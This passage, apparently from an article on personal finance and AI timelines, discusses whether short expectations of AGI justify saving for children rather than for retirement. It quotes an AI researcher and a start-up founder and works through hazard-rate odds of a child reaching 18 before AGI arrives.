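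Having children may give people with short timelines a reason to save. According to 不懂经, the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken has stopped saving for retirement because he finds it hard to imagine the world when he is 60. But Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, told Price that the next few years were his last chance to build wealth for himself and his children. He shares the fear of a permanent underclass. The reader who teaches his children repairs also wants to leave them a nest egg, for the same reason.

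Choudery's argument is stronger for children than for their parents, who will have earned wages for part of their lives. If AI ends paid work before a child grows up, whatever the child inherits may be all the property they ever have. Saving in a fund that can only pay university fees makes less sense. Assuming a constant hazard rate, a child born now has a 2% chance of reaching 18 before AGI if the median arrival date is three years away, and a 29% chance if it is ten. Universities may well survive AGI, but parents who doubt it can use an ordinary investment account, which could pay for a degree, a house or food.
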